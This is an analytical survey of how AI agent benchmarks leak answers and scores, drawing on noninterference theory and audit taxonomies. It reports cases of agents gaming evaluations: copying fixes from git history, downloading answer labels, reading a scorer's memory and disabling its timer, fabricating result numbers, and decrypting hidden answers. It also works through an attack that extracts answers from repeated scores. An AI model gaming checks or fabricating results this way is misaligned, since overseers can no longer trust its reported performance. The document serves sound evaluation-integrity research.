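Whether the agent may recall the key depends on what a pass is supposed to show. If a pass should show that the agent can discover a weakness by examining a running program, recalling the key defeats the purpose. If it should show how much danger the agent poses to people who run D-Tale, recall is fair, since a real attacker can use anything public. A better reviewing model would not have helped much, because the benchmark's authors had not decided which of these a pass should show.

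Reviewers agree more easily when an evaluation's designers have decided what the agent may see and change. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. In one task, the agent was instructed to run three scripts in order and report the labels of two lines in the final plot. It read the labels in the plotting script's code without running anything. The human reviewer and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored this a 3, which means a clear violation that affects the result.

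The reviewing models also flagged almost all the CVE-Bench runs as suspicious. Mohl and colleagues think this is probably because the benchmark's tasks involve seeking out information that is normally off limits. A rule that forbids an agent to learn any secrets would count every honest success on such a benchmark as a violation. A mathematical version of the rule has the same problem.

### Noninterference

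In computer security, noninterference is a precise way of expressing that one part of a system learns nothing from another. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in a 1982 paper. *Noninterference*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides about the paper, lists the four stages of their approach: determining what a community needs, expressing this as a formal requirement, modeling the system, and verifying that the system meets the requirement. An audit follows the same order but starts from the claim instead of a community's needs.

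*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) restates the definition for a system in which every action belongs to one of several parts. Part U does not interfere with part V if deleting all of U's actions from any history would leave the outputs V sees unchanged.

For an evaluation, it is simpler to swap a secret than to delete an action. Let p stand for the permitted inputs, h for the protected facts and a for a sequence of actions by the agent. Let O(p, h, a) be everything the agent observes while carrying out those actions, with any random numbers held fixed. Noninterference then requires that

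O(p, h, a) = O(p, h′, a)

for all p and a, and for any two versions h and h′ of the protected facts. An auditor of the login task could replace the hidden tests with different ones and repeat the same commands. If a command that lists files now prints a different test name, the equation fails and there is a leak.

Although the equation fixes the actions, it also covers an agent that chooses each action based on what it has observed so far. The agent's first observation is the same under h and h′, so with the same random seed it chooses the same first action. It then receives the same second observation, and so on to the end. The agent therefore submits the same work under h and h′, so the work cannot contain anything it learned about the protected facts during the run. Noninterference does not rule out contamination, because what the model memorized in training is not an observation.

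Nobody can try every possible sequence of actions. Goguen and Meseguer's "unwinding theorem", in Rushby's version, reduces the problem to single steps. It starts by grouping together the states of the system that look the same to the agent. The system is secure if three things hold:

1. Two states that look the same give the agent the same output for the same action.
2. They still look the same after the same action in both.
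3. An action by a part that must not influence the agent never changes how the state looks to it.

But this requirement is too strict for many agent tasks, in which the agent is supposed to discover the hidden fact. For example, what a robot sees around a corner while looking for the exit of a maze depends on where the exit is, so O varies with h. The equation holds only for mazes in which the robot never sees the exit. Likewise, an agent that breaks into a program on CVE-Bench will usually see something the program was meant to keep from it.

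Rushby's answer is channel control, which lets information flow only through named channels. His example is a device that encrypts messages before they go out on a network. The body of each message must pass through the encryption unit, while the header bypasses it because the network must be able to read the address. The incoming side inevitably influences the outgoing side, and the policy allows this only through these two routes.

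A simple version for evaluations adds one term. Let C(p, h, a) be what the permitted channels deliver, such as the robot's camera image or the attacked program's replies. The requirement becomes:

if C(p, h, a) = C(p, h′, a), then O(p, h, a) = O(p, h′, a).

If two versions of the facts look the same through the permitted channels, the agent must not be able to tell them apart by any other means. For example, the robot may see the exit through its camera but may not read the exit's coordinates from the simulator's memory.

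Rushby's own definition is more elaborate because it follows information through chains of intermediaries. Shortcuts have led to errors in this field. Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt to allow for such channels was incorrect, as they later recognised. Another method, removing the permitted channels and proving that nothing else connected the parts, turned out to have a subtle flaw.

The formula also does not specify what a permitted channel should carry, which Rushby treats as a separate problem. If an auditor lists the entire web as a permitted channel, an agent that downloads the answers still satisfies the formula.

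The same idea applies to reward channels and side effects. The agent should affect its score only through the work it submits, and the score should affect the agent only through feedback that the claim allows. One run should not affect another.

### BenchShield's lifecycle and seven conditions

To apply these rules, an auditor needs to know where in a run to look. Zheng and colleagues divide a run into six stages for their BenchShield system: setup, agent phase, handoff, outcome computation, reward collection and release. At handoff, the agent's work passes to the grader. The grader scores it during outcome computation, and the harness reads the result during reward collection. Outcome computation and reward collection are separate stages because a correct grader doesn't help if the harness reads the score from a file the agent can write to.

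Zheng and colleagues gathered failures that earlier researchers had reported and traced each one from its source to the score. They grouped failures together only if they broke the same boundary and called for the same evidence and the same repair. The result was seven conditions, which the login task can illustrate:

- I1, observation integrity: the agent cannot see protected facts. The login task breaks this condition if the container holds a later version of the program with the fix.
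- I2, authority integrity: the agent cannot control anything that belongs to the grader. An agent that edits the password tests breaks it.
- I3, handoff integrity: only the declared work reaches the grader. Suppose the agent should hand in one repaired file, but a settings file it created travels along and changes how the tests run.
- I4, reward provenance: the score comes from the trusted grader. A harness that reads the word "passed" from a file written by the agent breaks this condition.
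- I5, failure handling: crashes, timeouts and garbled results do not count as passes. Here the breach would be a repaired program that hangs until the tests time out, after which the harness records a success.
- I6, release and reset integrity: logs, feedback and leftovers carry nothing to an agent that it should not have. The previous agent's fix in the git history is a breach.
- I7, semantic adequacy: a pass means what the benchmark intends. The condition fails if the program now rejects an empty password and a missing one, as the tests demand, but admits anyone who types a single space.

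The harness and its surroundings can supply evidence about the first six. I7 requires judgement, so BenchShield records it as an open question for a reviewer.

Zheng and colleagues wrote their model in TLA+, a language for describing systems exactly, and had a program explore its possible states. Set-ups that should be safe must never reach a state that breaks I1 to I6, and for unsafe ones the program should produce an example of how they fail. The program also has to find at least one legitimate way for the agent to pass. Without that check, an evaluation that hid everything from the agent, including the task's own inputs, would count as secure. These checks test the logic of the model, not whether a particular container enforces the rules.

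### A worked example: matching customer records

The record-matching task in which Zheng and colleagues saw one agent copy the answers comes from Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line work. The agent receives a telecom company's noisy billing records and has to work out which ones belong to the same customer. BenchShield's permission list for the task comes down to five entries:

- The agent may read the billing records.
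- The labels, which give the correct grouping, belong to the grader. So does a second set of labels for a stress test. The agent may use neither.
- The agent may use the network, but not the copy of the labels in the task's public repository.
- The agent hands in a single file with its customer groups, and the file may contain only data.
- A reviewer must decide whether the agent inferred the groups from the records or copied them from the published labels.

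The third entry is a rule that the task did not enforce. The agent that copied the answers found the repository, downloaded both sets of labels, converted them into the required format and submitted the file. It passed all ten tests and received the full reward.

The grader ran in isolation, and the agent never touched it. The file had the right name and format and arrived by the only authorised route, so the handoff, the grading and the collection of the score all worked correctly. But the agent broke I1 when it downloaded the labels, and that left a question under I7. A file of customer groups doesn't show how someone produced it, so even a perfect comparison with the correct answer cannot distinguish this agent from the one that did the work honestly. The evidence has to come from the run itself, for example from a record of what the agent downloaded.

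The case also shows how much depends on one line of the list, the exception for the repository. If the authors had permitted network access without that exception, the download would have come through a permitted channel and satisfied the formal requirement. To write the exception, someone had to know that a public copy existed and decide that the agent should not use it.

BenchShield drafts most of the list from the task's files and settings. The authors add only the entries it cannot infer, such as what the agent should deliver and the role of any ambiguous resource. If they forget an entry, the gap stays visible, so the omission does not hide a path the software has found. BenchShield can also run without any handwritten entries by using language models to interpret the task's files. This saves a great deal of work, but the models can rely only on intentions that the authors wrote down.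 The reviewers of the D-Tale run had the same difficulty.

### How the classifications compare

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, present BenchJack, a program that audits a benchmark by trying to get a high score without doing the tasks. They sort the flaws it looks for into eight classes:

- V1: the agent and the grader are not properly separated.
- V2: the answers come with the test.
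- V3: the grader runs code or parses data that the agent controls.
- V4: the agent can slip instructions to a language model that acts as judge.
- V5: the grader matches text too loosely.
- V6: the grading logic has gaps.
- V7: the grader trusts output that the agent can influence.
- V8: the agent has more permissions than it needs.

Houlamy and colleagues sort attacks, rather than flaws, into six classes. Zhu and colleagues used the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to assess SWE-bench Verified. Mohl and colleagues summarise the checklist's two broad requirements, task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at the task only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the result is positive if and only if the agent succeeded at the task.

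Zheng and colleagues mapped BenchJack's classes to their own conditions. The last two columns of the table are based on a comparison of the definitions.

| Kind of flaw | BenchShield | BenchJack | SplitBench | Agentic Benchmark Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged state | I1 | V2; V1 or V8 if they expose a protected fact | Disclosure of evaluation information; access-policy misuse | Task validity |
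| Reward channel, from agent to score | I2, I3, I4, I5 | V1, V3, V4, V7; V5 or V6 if a failure counts as a pass | Forged observations; tampering with acceptance checks; malicious evidence | Outcome validity |
| Reward channel, from score to agent | I6 (feedback and logs) | No class of its own | No class of its own | Task validity |
| Environment side effect | I6 (leftovers) | V1 or V8 if changes survive | Cross-case interference; access-policy misuse | Either, depending on what the change affects |
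| Weak tests without a leak | I7 | V5, V6 | Out of scope | Outcome validity |

A single incident can fall into several rows. Zheng and colleagues found 110 exploits that began with one kind of link and ended with another, and 106 of them crossed from one condition to another. The isolation items in BenchJack's checklist are numbered I1 to I6 and can be confused with BenchShield's conditions, but the two are unrelated.

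The biggest disagreement is over what counts as a flaw. V1 and V8 describe circumstances that make leaks possible, such as a shared container or administrator rights. Zheng and colleagues label such a finding only if a path leads from it to something that matters for the score. Two auditors could therefore agree on every fact about a benchmark and still report very different numbers of flaws. BenchJack's broader count is useful for designing a benchmark, since a later change may make a needless permission dangerous, but the narrower count is better for judging an existing score.

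The classifications also differ on answers that are already public. Wang and colleagues place a solution that the agent can download from a public address in V2. BenchShield treats the downloaded customer labels as a breach of I1. Houlamy and colleagues put published solutions out of scope, whether the agent remembers them or finds them on a permitted site, because no grading system can hide what is already public. That limit is reasonable for a tool that protects grading, but an auditor can't adopt it, because copying makes the score just as misleading whichever tool was supposed to prevent it.

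Houlamy and colleagues use "malicious evidence" to mean output designed to attack the grader. BenchShield has no single counterpart to this category. In one of the tasks Houlamy and colleagues converted, the agent's code could report a huge number and make the grader run out of memory. Whether this is leakage depends on I5, because the agent gains nothing unless the crash counts as a pass. In that case, the agent has reached its score by a forbidden path.

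Cross-case interference and I6 overlap less than they appear to in the table. SplitBench's cross-case interference class includes one test affecting the next within a single grading session, whereas I6 is mainly about what passes between the agent's interactions and between runs.

Weak tests are a validity problem but not, by themselves, leakage. In a Terminal-Bench task that Houlamy and colleagues converted, the agent has to count the tokens (the units of text a language model processes) in a dataset and write the number to a file. The test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the file. One agent, told to pass without solving the task, wrote down every number below ten million. It saw nothing it shouldn't have and affected the score only through the file it was supposed to submit. Fixing this requires a stricter test, since better isolation would not have stopped the agent.

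In the login program example, an agent might write code that rejects only the two passwords in the hidden tests. If it guessed those passwords from the description of the bug, the only problem is a weak test. If it learned them by reading the hidden tests, there is also a leak.

Guessable answers also raise scores without any leak. Mohl and colleagues describe agents on CORE-Bench that guessed a paper's p-value was below 0.05 because so many papers report one. Other validity problems lower scores, such as a broken tool or a test that rejects "light blue" when the expected answer is "blue". An auditor should report these problems too, but closing leaks will not fix them.

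## Privileged state: answers and hidden facts the agent can read

An agent exploits privileged state simply by reading a fact it should not have, so its submission can look exactly like an honest solution. In a simulator, the fact is usually a number that a developer passed to the agent by mistake or for convenience. For a language-model agent, it is more often a document, such as a script, a later version of a program or a web page.

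### Simulators

A simulator must store the full state of its world to run. Suppose a robot arm has to find and lift a cup using a camera. The program that draws the camera image has the cup's exact coordinates, which developers like to have available while debugging. If the coordinates stay in the data the agent receives, the arm can reach for the cup without using the image, and its score no longer supports a claim about grasping from images. Object ID numbers can cause a subtler leak. If the simulator always creates the target object first, the target's ID number is enough to distinguish it from ten similar objects.

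An auditor can test whether the agent uses the suspect number by replacing it with its value from another episode and changing nothing else. This is a practical version of the noninterference equation. If the arm reaches for where the cup stood in the other episode, it was relying on the number. If it succeeds as often as before, the agent could read the number but did not need it. A value from another episode makes a better test than zero or random noise, because a neural network may perform worse on any input unlike those in its training.

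Random events can leak too. A simulator computes them from a starting number called the seed, so with a fixed seed and deterministic rules, every "chance" event is settled before the agent's first move. A reinforcement-learning agent can learn these events through repetition, as the Brute did on Atari. A language-model agent that can read both the seed and the simulator's code can compute them, which is quicker. In a simulated stock market, for example, it could run a copy of the market ahead of time and look up tomorrow's prices. An auditor can check for this by repeating the evaluation with new seeds that the agent cannot read. A large fall in the score means that the agent depended on the old events, but it doesn't show whether the agent memorised or computed them.

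A step counter can be privileged information, and many environments include one in what the agent observes. Suppose an agent must press a button when a lamp lights up, and the lamp always lights up at step 40. With the counter, the agent can ignore the lamp. The agent can also use the counter to tell when the episode will end. A walking robot rewarded for distance can then throw itself forward on the last step, because there is no penalty for falling once the episode is over. Whether the counter is privileged depends on the claim being tested, since a delivery robot with a real deadline ought to know the time. Deleting the counter may not help if the schedule stays fixed, because an agent with a memory can count the steps itself. Varying the lamp's delay and the episode length removes the advantage and also shows whether the agent relied on it.

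### Privileged teachers

Researchers also provide privileged state on purpose during training. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017), Lerrel Pinto and colleagues trained robots with two networks. The actor chose movements using only images. The critic, which received the simulator's full state, estimated how well the robot was doing so that training could correct the actor. In *Learning by Cheating* (2019), Dian Chen and colleagues trained a driving agent that knew the road layout and the positions of other vehicles, then had it teach a second agent that drove by camera.

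This is legitimate because the policy being tested does not receive the privileged facts. Let s be the full state, o what the camera shows and a the action. The critic computes a value V(s), but the actor is a policy π(a | o), which has no input for s. After training, the developer discards the critic and tests π(a | o), so the privileged facts can affect the score only through what the actor has learned. If the developer instead tests a policy π(a | s), the score applies only where someone can supply s. Training with privileged facts is also not legitimate if they concern the test tasks themselves, because the actor could then have memorised the answers, which would be contamination.

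*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda et al., 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents. The same model serves as teacher and student, but only the teacher receives notes on how a stronger model solved the task. The notes contain the stronger model's full tool calls, only the names of the tools, or a hint that the model being trained wrote for itself after reading the successful run. Only the student is tested, on tasks held out from training. On trip planning, the best variant raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 23.6% to 44.1%, while ordinary reinforcement learning reached 27.5%.

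Because the two parts share one model, the student might keep writing as if it had the notes. Penaloza and colleagues searched every message for ten words and phrases, including "secret", "privileged" and "hint", and counted a run as leaking if any of them appeared. In training runs with notes, the share of leaking runs rose over time for all three kinds of notes and was highest for bare tool names. Penalizing each occurrence lowered the share somewhat and did not noticeably affect performance. When the student worked without notes, the share did not meaningfully increase over 300 training steps.

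This method detects only mentions of the notes, so it can miss a model that follows a list of tool calls to the letter without ever writing "hint". It can also flag text that reveals nothing, such as the reminder to "avoid mentioning hints" that the model writes in one run printed in the paper. The student's input contains no notes during the test, which is better assurance than the detector provides. The scores have a different weakness, selection on test data (L1.3). Penaloza and colleagues reported each run's best average over three consecutive checkpoints, and the runs peaked at different times. They scored every method this way, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

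### Answers in the task's own files

In a container, the materials for a task may include the answer, as they did for the CORE-Bench agent that read two line labels in a plotting script. Mohl and colleagues found that tasks in both the easy and medium versions of the benchmark frequently exposed the answer, either in plotting code or in results files.

Benchmark developers can delete a results file before the agent starts, but a script that draws a labeled line has to contain the label. The fault is in the question, which anyone can answer by reading the code. A question about a number that only the full computation produces would not have this problem.

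The agent in that run almost certainly copied its answer, because the transcript shows it wondering whether running only the last of the three scripts would be enough, and then running none. If it had read the script and also run the whole analysis, we couldn't tell from the transcript whether it had copied the answer or reached it honestly.

Sometimes the answer is in the task description. In several SWE-bench Verified tasks, Mohl and colleagues found that the original bug report spelled out the correct fix, including the files to change. They call this arguably allowable, although it makes the tasks trivial. The permission list lets the agent read the description, so the agent has read nothing it shouldn't. The fault is in the task, which doesn't test the ability it is meant to test.

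Other benchmarks have exposed their answers. According to Wang and colleagues, the BenchJack program used leaked reference answers when it attacked WebArena, which tests agents on websites. Mohl and colleagues mention that SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, had file-system faults that could let agents reach the answers. An agent may even read an answer from a running grader, in which case the leak also involves the reward channel.

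### Later versions in the git history

A harness can set up a bug-fixing task by copying a project's whole repository and checking out the version just before the fix. Git then changes the files in the working folder but keeps the later versions in a database inside the same folder. If a branch or release tag points to those versions, an agent can find the fix with ordinary git commands, without a network connection or special permissions.

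The best-known case is IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. Wang and colleagues report that it obtained roughly a quarter of its correct answers by listing the repository's commit history and copying the fix. Those answers account for about 20 points, so its score without copying would fall between about 61%, if it failed all of those tasks, and 81.4%, if it solved them all anyway. The number of copied answers doesn't show how many of the tasks the model could have solved itself, but a new run with the fixes removed from the history can narrow the range. In Jain's audit, such a run lowered the score by far less than the number of copied fixes would suggest.

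Agents did the same on SWE-bench Verified. NIST reports that users found them searching the history for information about the code's future state. Mohl and colleagues found runs in which the model located the human-written fix and reproduced it exactly.

To show that an agent copied a fix, an auditor should look for command output that contains the fix, followed by a submission that matches it. The command alone proves little, because its output may stop before the fix. A matching submission alone is also weak evidence, because many one-line repairs have only one natural form and a model may reproduce the fix from its training data.

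### Simulated users and tools

Some benchmarks, such as tau-bench, include a simulated user. In tau-bench, a language model plays a customer, and the agent has to get information from the customer before it can help. The simulator's instructions are privileged state, which it should reveal only in reply to sensible questions. If it recites all of them in its first message, it gives the agent facts that the agent was supposed to ask for. An auditor can check for this by comparing the customer's messages with the instructions and marking facts that the customer volunteered.

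The choice of simulator may therefore affect the score. To save money, Penaloza and colleagues replaced GPT-4o, tau-bench's usual simulated customer, with a smaller model. This is reasonable for comparing training methods under the same conditions, but a more talkative customer could make the task easier, so their percentages may not be comparable with results that use GPT-4o.

Tools can reveal facts through their names, descriptions and error messages. An error message that prints the expected value is an obvious leak. A leak is harder to spot when a benchmark offers each task only the tools its solution needs. Penaloza and colleagues treat just the sequence of tool names from a successful run as privileged information, and a tailored set of tools gives away part of that information.

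### Answers on the web

Once a benchmark is public, copies of its questions spread to places its authors do not control. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, a different team from BenchJack's, studied this on six sets of medical questions. They mainly used Tongyi Deep Research, an agent that searches the web over many steps and leaves a full record of what it read. They distinguish three levels of exposure:

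- Benchmark metadata leakage: the search results include addresses that point to a benchmark or to a site known for hosting test questions.
- Question-context leakage: a page contains the wording of the question, or very specific context such as the article it came from, but not the answer.
- Explicit answer leakage: a page contains both the question and the correct answer.

Only explicit answers reliably raised accuracy. When benchmark addresses turned up in the search results, the agent did better on four of the six sets and worse on the other two. Finding the question's wording without the answer did not consistently help either. With an explicit answer, the agent got 74% of the affected questions right on MedXpertQA, a difficult set where it averaged 41%. An auditor who counts every hit on a dataset site as a leak will therefore flag many harmless runs, and will also miss answers on forums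 and exam-preparation pages if dataset sites are all they check.

The agent found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, but to only about 1% of those in MedXpertQA. MedMCQA is older, and exam sites have had years to copy it.

Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4% on 149 questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, which is probably too high. The agent found explicit answers to only three of these questions, which can account for at most 2 percentage points. The 4% seems to come from comparing the score on all the questions, 24.8%, with the score on those for which no benchmark address appeared, 20.8%. But their own analysis indicates that such addresses do not raise scores by themselves, so part of the gap may exist because the questions without them were harder.

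An agent can find many leaked answers without its score rising much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. It scored 97% without web search, so the leaks had almost no room to raise its score, which was 99% with search.

#### Glasseek's leakage rates

Pang and colleagues measured the effect more directly by comparing agents with and without defences against leaks. Their evaluation software, part of the Glasseek project, blocks known benchmark hosts and any address containing a benchmark's name. It applies the same rules to search queries and results, and stops the agent from reading answer files on the local computer. They counted a run as leaking only if its requests matched a list of suspicious patterns and a language model judged that the returned content closely matched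 the question. Some of these runs found the reference answers, and others found solutions that earlier agents had left on the web.

| Agent | Leaking runs | Accuracy on leaking runs, without and with defences | Overall accuracy, without and with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% → 51.9% | 71.3% → 70.8% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% → 76.2% | 64.2% → 64.1% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% → 75.4% | 70.2% → 69.6% |
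| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% → 62.2% | 68.6% → 65.9% |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% → 46.5% | 63.4% → 58.3% |

An agent's leakage rate alone is a poor guide to how far its score will fall when defences are added. BigBang-V1 leaked more than twice as often as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but defences lowered their scores by almost the same amount, because BigBang-V1 could solve most of the affected questions anyway. Agents-A1 could not solve most of its affected questions, and its score fell by 5.1 points. The drop put it behind Pang and colleagues' own agent, Glasseeker-9B, which scored 61.6%. Pang and colleagues have an interest in this result, and the table in their paper gives no leakage rate for Glasseeker-9B.

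NIST cites a much larger figure from the evaluation company Scale AI, which caught models looking up benchmark answers online and found that blocking Hugging Face lowered performance by about 15%. NIST does not specify whether this drop applies to a whole benchmark or only to the questions whose answers the models had found. If 3% of questions leaked, a 15-point drop on those questions alone would lower the overall score by less than half a point.

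#### The encrypted answers of BrowseComp

BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web. It publishes its answers in encrypted form so that an ordinary search will not reveal them. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had nevertheless recognised which test it was taking and recovered the encrypted answers.

Few answers were affected. In tests where several agents worked together, an improved detection system flagged 11 unintended solutions of all kinds, according to the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those 11 problems. Eight answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also flagged 11 solutions for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five were still correct when rerun, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

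For the best single-agent results, Anthropic marked the newly found cases as wrong, three for Opus 4.6 and nine for Sonnet 4.6, instead of rerunning the problems. This correction is harsher, because reruns in the other setting showed that the models could often solve such problems honestly.

The effect on the scores was tiny, but the episode suggests that encrypting a benchmark's answers may not be enough to protect them. Encryption prevents an agent from finding an answer by accident, but it may not stop one that looks for the answer and can run code. Encryption could also hide the leak from a filter that compares web pages with the text of the question, because an encrypted copy doesn't contain that text.

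### When looking things up is the task

Blocking all web access would prevent these leaks, but it would also make a benchmark like BrowseComp pointless, because BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on ordinary web pages. An agent that finds the fact in a copy of the answer key has not done that task. Pang and colleagues accept that using such a copy may be fine in everyday life, but consider it a threat to the validity of a test.

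Leakage is harder to distinguish from legitimate research when a question comes from a particular article. Wang and colleagues count finding that article as question-context leakage. That makes sense if the claim is that the agent can reason about medicine without help, but not if the claim is that it can research a medical question, because finding the article is then good research.

Valyu Deep Research appears to search selected sources, such as the PubMed database of medical research, rather than the general web. Its leakage rate was zero on 100 MedQA questions and 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in PubMed. A doctor with a research question would search PubMed too, so a developer measuring research skill could reasonably accept most of these cases as legitimate.

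Blocking sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face also has a drawback, because they host software and documentation that a programmer would use as well as benchmark answers. An agent that scores lower with both sites blocked may have lost access to the answers or to the software and documentation. But leaving the sites open, as NIST points out, unfairly disadvantages models that respect the intent of the instructions.

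### Separating search from copying

On MedMCQA, Tongyi Deep Research scored 72.5% without web search and 87.3% with it. During the search run, it found explicit answers to 507 of the 2,089 questions. It got about 95% of those questions right and about 85% of the others, according to the paper's figures.

If the agent would have got 85% of the 507 questions right without the leaked answers, the leaks added about 2.5 points to its overall score. If searching would not have helped on those questions, so that it would have got only 72.5% right, they added about 5.4 points. Either way, most of the gain came from something other than the detected leaks. Both estimates assume that the leaked questions were about as difficult as the rest, as Wang and colleagues do in their comparisons. That could easily be wrong, since old and widely copied questions may be easier.

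It is better to compare runs on the same tasks, with several attempts at each, under three conditions:

1. No web access.
2. Web access with known leaks blocked.
3. Open web access.

The gain from the first condition to the second measures the value of legitimate search. The first condition also shows how much the model already knows. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp questions without looking anything up.

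The gain from the second condition to the third combines the benefit of the leaks with the harm that blocking does to legitimate work. An auditor can separate the two by dividing the tasks according to whether the agent found a leaked answer in the open condition. Where it found none, any drop under blocking must come from lost legitimate access or chance. Suppose blocking lowers accuracy by 30 points on the 10% of tasks where the agent found a leaked answer and by 4 points on the rest. The overall score falls by 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6 points. If blocking harms legitimate work equally in both groups, the leaks add 26 points on the affected tasks, or 2.6 points overall. The other 4 points come from the harm to legitimate work, so an auditor who attributed the whole drop to leakage would overstate the effect of the leaks by a factor of about 2.5.

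The Glasseek figures can be checked this way. For Agents-A1, 11.2% of runs leaked, and accuracy on those runs fell by 45.1 points. Multiplying the two gives 5.05 points, close to the overall fall of 5.1. The same calculation nearly matches the overall fall for each of the other four agents. So either the defences barely reduced accuracy on runs that did not leak, or Pang and colleagues applied them only to the leaking runs, in which case the table cannot show such a reduction.

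Chance can also look like leakage if an auditor reruns only the successes. An agent that solves a problem four times out of five will sometimes fail on a second attempt, even if nothing has changed. Chance may explain some of the three BrowseComp problems that Opus 4.6 failed the second time. Rerunning a similar number of successes that the detection system had not flagged, with the same sites blocked, would show how many failures to expect without a leak.

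## Reward channels: how scores and graders leak

A grader must have information the agent lacks, such as the expected answer, and must examine what the agent produced. These requirements can let the agent read the grader, learn from its feedback, or alter whatever the grader measures. In the login task, the agent could read the two test passwords while the tests run, resubmit until the harness reports a pass, or edit the tests so that any program passes.

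### Reading the grader

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a clear case. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics chip. The scorer computed the correct result, ran o3's kernel and compared its output with that result. The scorer and the kernel ran in the same process, so the kernel could inspect the scorer's memory. o3's code traced back through the function calls that had led to it, found the correct result and returned it.

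The answer computed by the scorer is privileged state, which the agent reached through the reward channel. The fault was that the scorer computed it where the agent's code could read it. No answer file existed before the run, so searching the container beforehand would not have caught the leak. o3 also tampered with the measurement by disabling the step that makes the timer wait for the graphics chip, which made its kernel appear almost infinitely fast.

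A grader's code can help an agent even if it contains no answers, because it shows what the grader fails to check. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave agents a five-step task that ran from preparing data to training and evaluating a model. The submission checker confirmed only that a report contained three numbers and that a model file existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker, made up plausible numbers and handed in an empty model file. The submission passed, and Thaman caught it only by recomputing the results on hidden data.

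METR's figures suggest that visible scoring code makes such exploits more common. o3 hacked 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a set of METR's software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times higher on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks in which the model could see the entire scoring function. But METR points out that the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder and that the two sets use different scaffolds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of visibility.

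### Error messages that contain the fix

Many harnesses tell an agent why an attempt failed, and the explanation can contain the answer. *Self-Reflective APIs* (Canedo and Chethan, 2026) found this fault in an experiment on how agents recover from rejected requests. The agents sent recipes to a program that enforced rules they could not be expected to know, such as which brand of gluten-free flour counted as safe for people with coeliac disease. When the program rejected a recipe, it replied with a generic error, a diagnosis in plain English, or the same diagnosis and a correction that the agent could insert into its next request.

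In an early version, the plain diagnosis worked about as well as the correction because it already contained the right brands, amounts and replacement ingredients. This result would have overturned the paper's main conclusion. Canedo and Chethan removed those details from the diagnoses, but the gap between diagnosis and correction did not widen as expected. A second leak was in the prompt, which included success criteria written for the experimenter. One criterion was that the agent should replace coconut milk with regular milk or cream. This is privileged state rather than feedback, and it helped the agents in all three conditions.

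With both leaks closed, corrections raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 60% to 96.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 46.7% to 86.7%. GPT-4o-mini rose from 50% to 63.3%, but with only 30 attempts per condition, that difference could be due to chance.

Unusually, the leak made the main result look worse, because it inflated the comparison group's scores and hid a real difference. An auditor who investigates only suspiciously good results would have missed it.

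The corrections also give the agent the fix, but that is allowed here because the claim is about how much corrections help. The same scores would not show that the agent knows the rules. In a second experiment, with a billing service, every model recovered in all 30 attempts when it received corrections. Canedo and Chethan also wrote the billing rules, and they caution that the corrections are very close to an answer key.

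To keep this from happening again, Canedo and Chethan wrote a script that lists the known fixes and searches for them in all the text the model can see. The script catches exact values and some paraphrases, but it can't determine how much a diagnosis should be allowed to hint at the fix. Even a diagnosis like "coconut milk is not traditional in French cuisine" narrows the options.

### Learning from repeated scores

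A score alone can also leak information about the answers if the agent can request it often enough. Suppose a test has n yes-no questions and the harness returns the percentage correct for any answer sheet. An agent that knows nothing about the subject fills in k sheets at random. Whenever a sheet scores below half, the agent reverses every answer on that sheet. It then answers each question by a majority vote of the sheets.

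1. For one sheet, let S be the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. With random answers, S averages zero and has a standard deviation of √n. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is about √(2n/π).
2. Reversing a sheet changes the sign of S, so every sheet now has at least as many right answers as wrong ones. Its average lead is √(2n/π) over n questions, or √(2/(πn)) per question. For n = 1,000 this is 0.025, which means that a sheet is right on a given question about 51.3% of the time.
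3. Take one question and count each correct vote as +1 and each wrong vote as −1. The total over k sheets averages k√(2/(πn)), with a standard deviation close to √k.
4. The majority is right when this total is positive. Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives the expected accuracy, Φ(√(2k/(πn))), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x.

With 100 submissions on 1,000 questions, the square root is 0.252 and the expected accuracy is 60%. That is more than six standard deviations above guessing, so it would look like overwhelming evidence of knowledge in an ordinary significance test. On new questions, the agent would score 50%. Short tests are easier to exploit. Ten submissions on 50 questions give an expected accuracy of about 64%.

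Hiding the exact score does little to stop this, because the agent used only whether each sheet scored above or below half. Weighting each sheet by its score's distance from half would raise the expected accuracy only from 60% to 62%, given by Φ(√(k/n)). Adding random noise to the scores also does little. Noise as large as the scores' own chance variation, about 1.6 percentage points on 1,000 questions, only doubles the number of submissions the agent needs.

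Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described essentially this attack in *The Ladder* (2015), a paper about competition leaderboards. Their defence announces a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Most random sheets then reveal almost nothing. In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues compare a result on the training data with the result on the held-out data, and reveal something about the held-out data only when the two clearly disagree.

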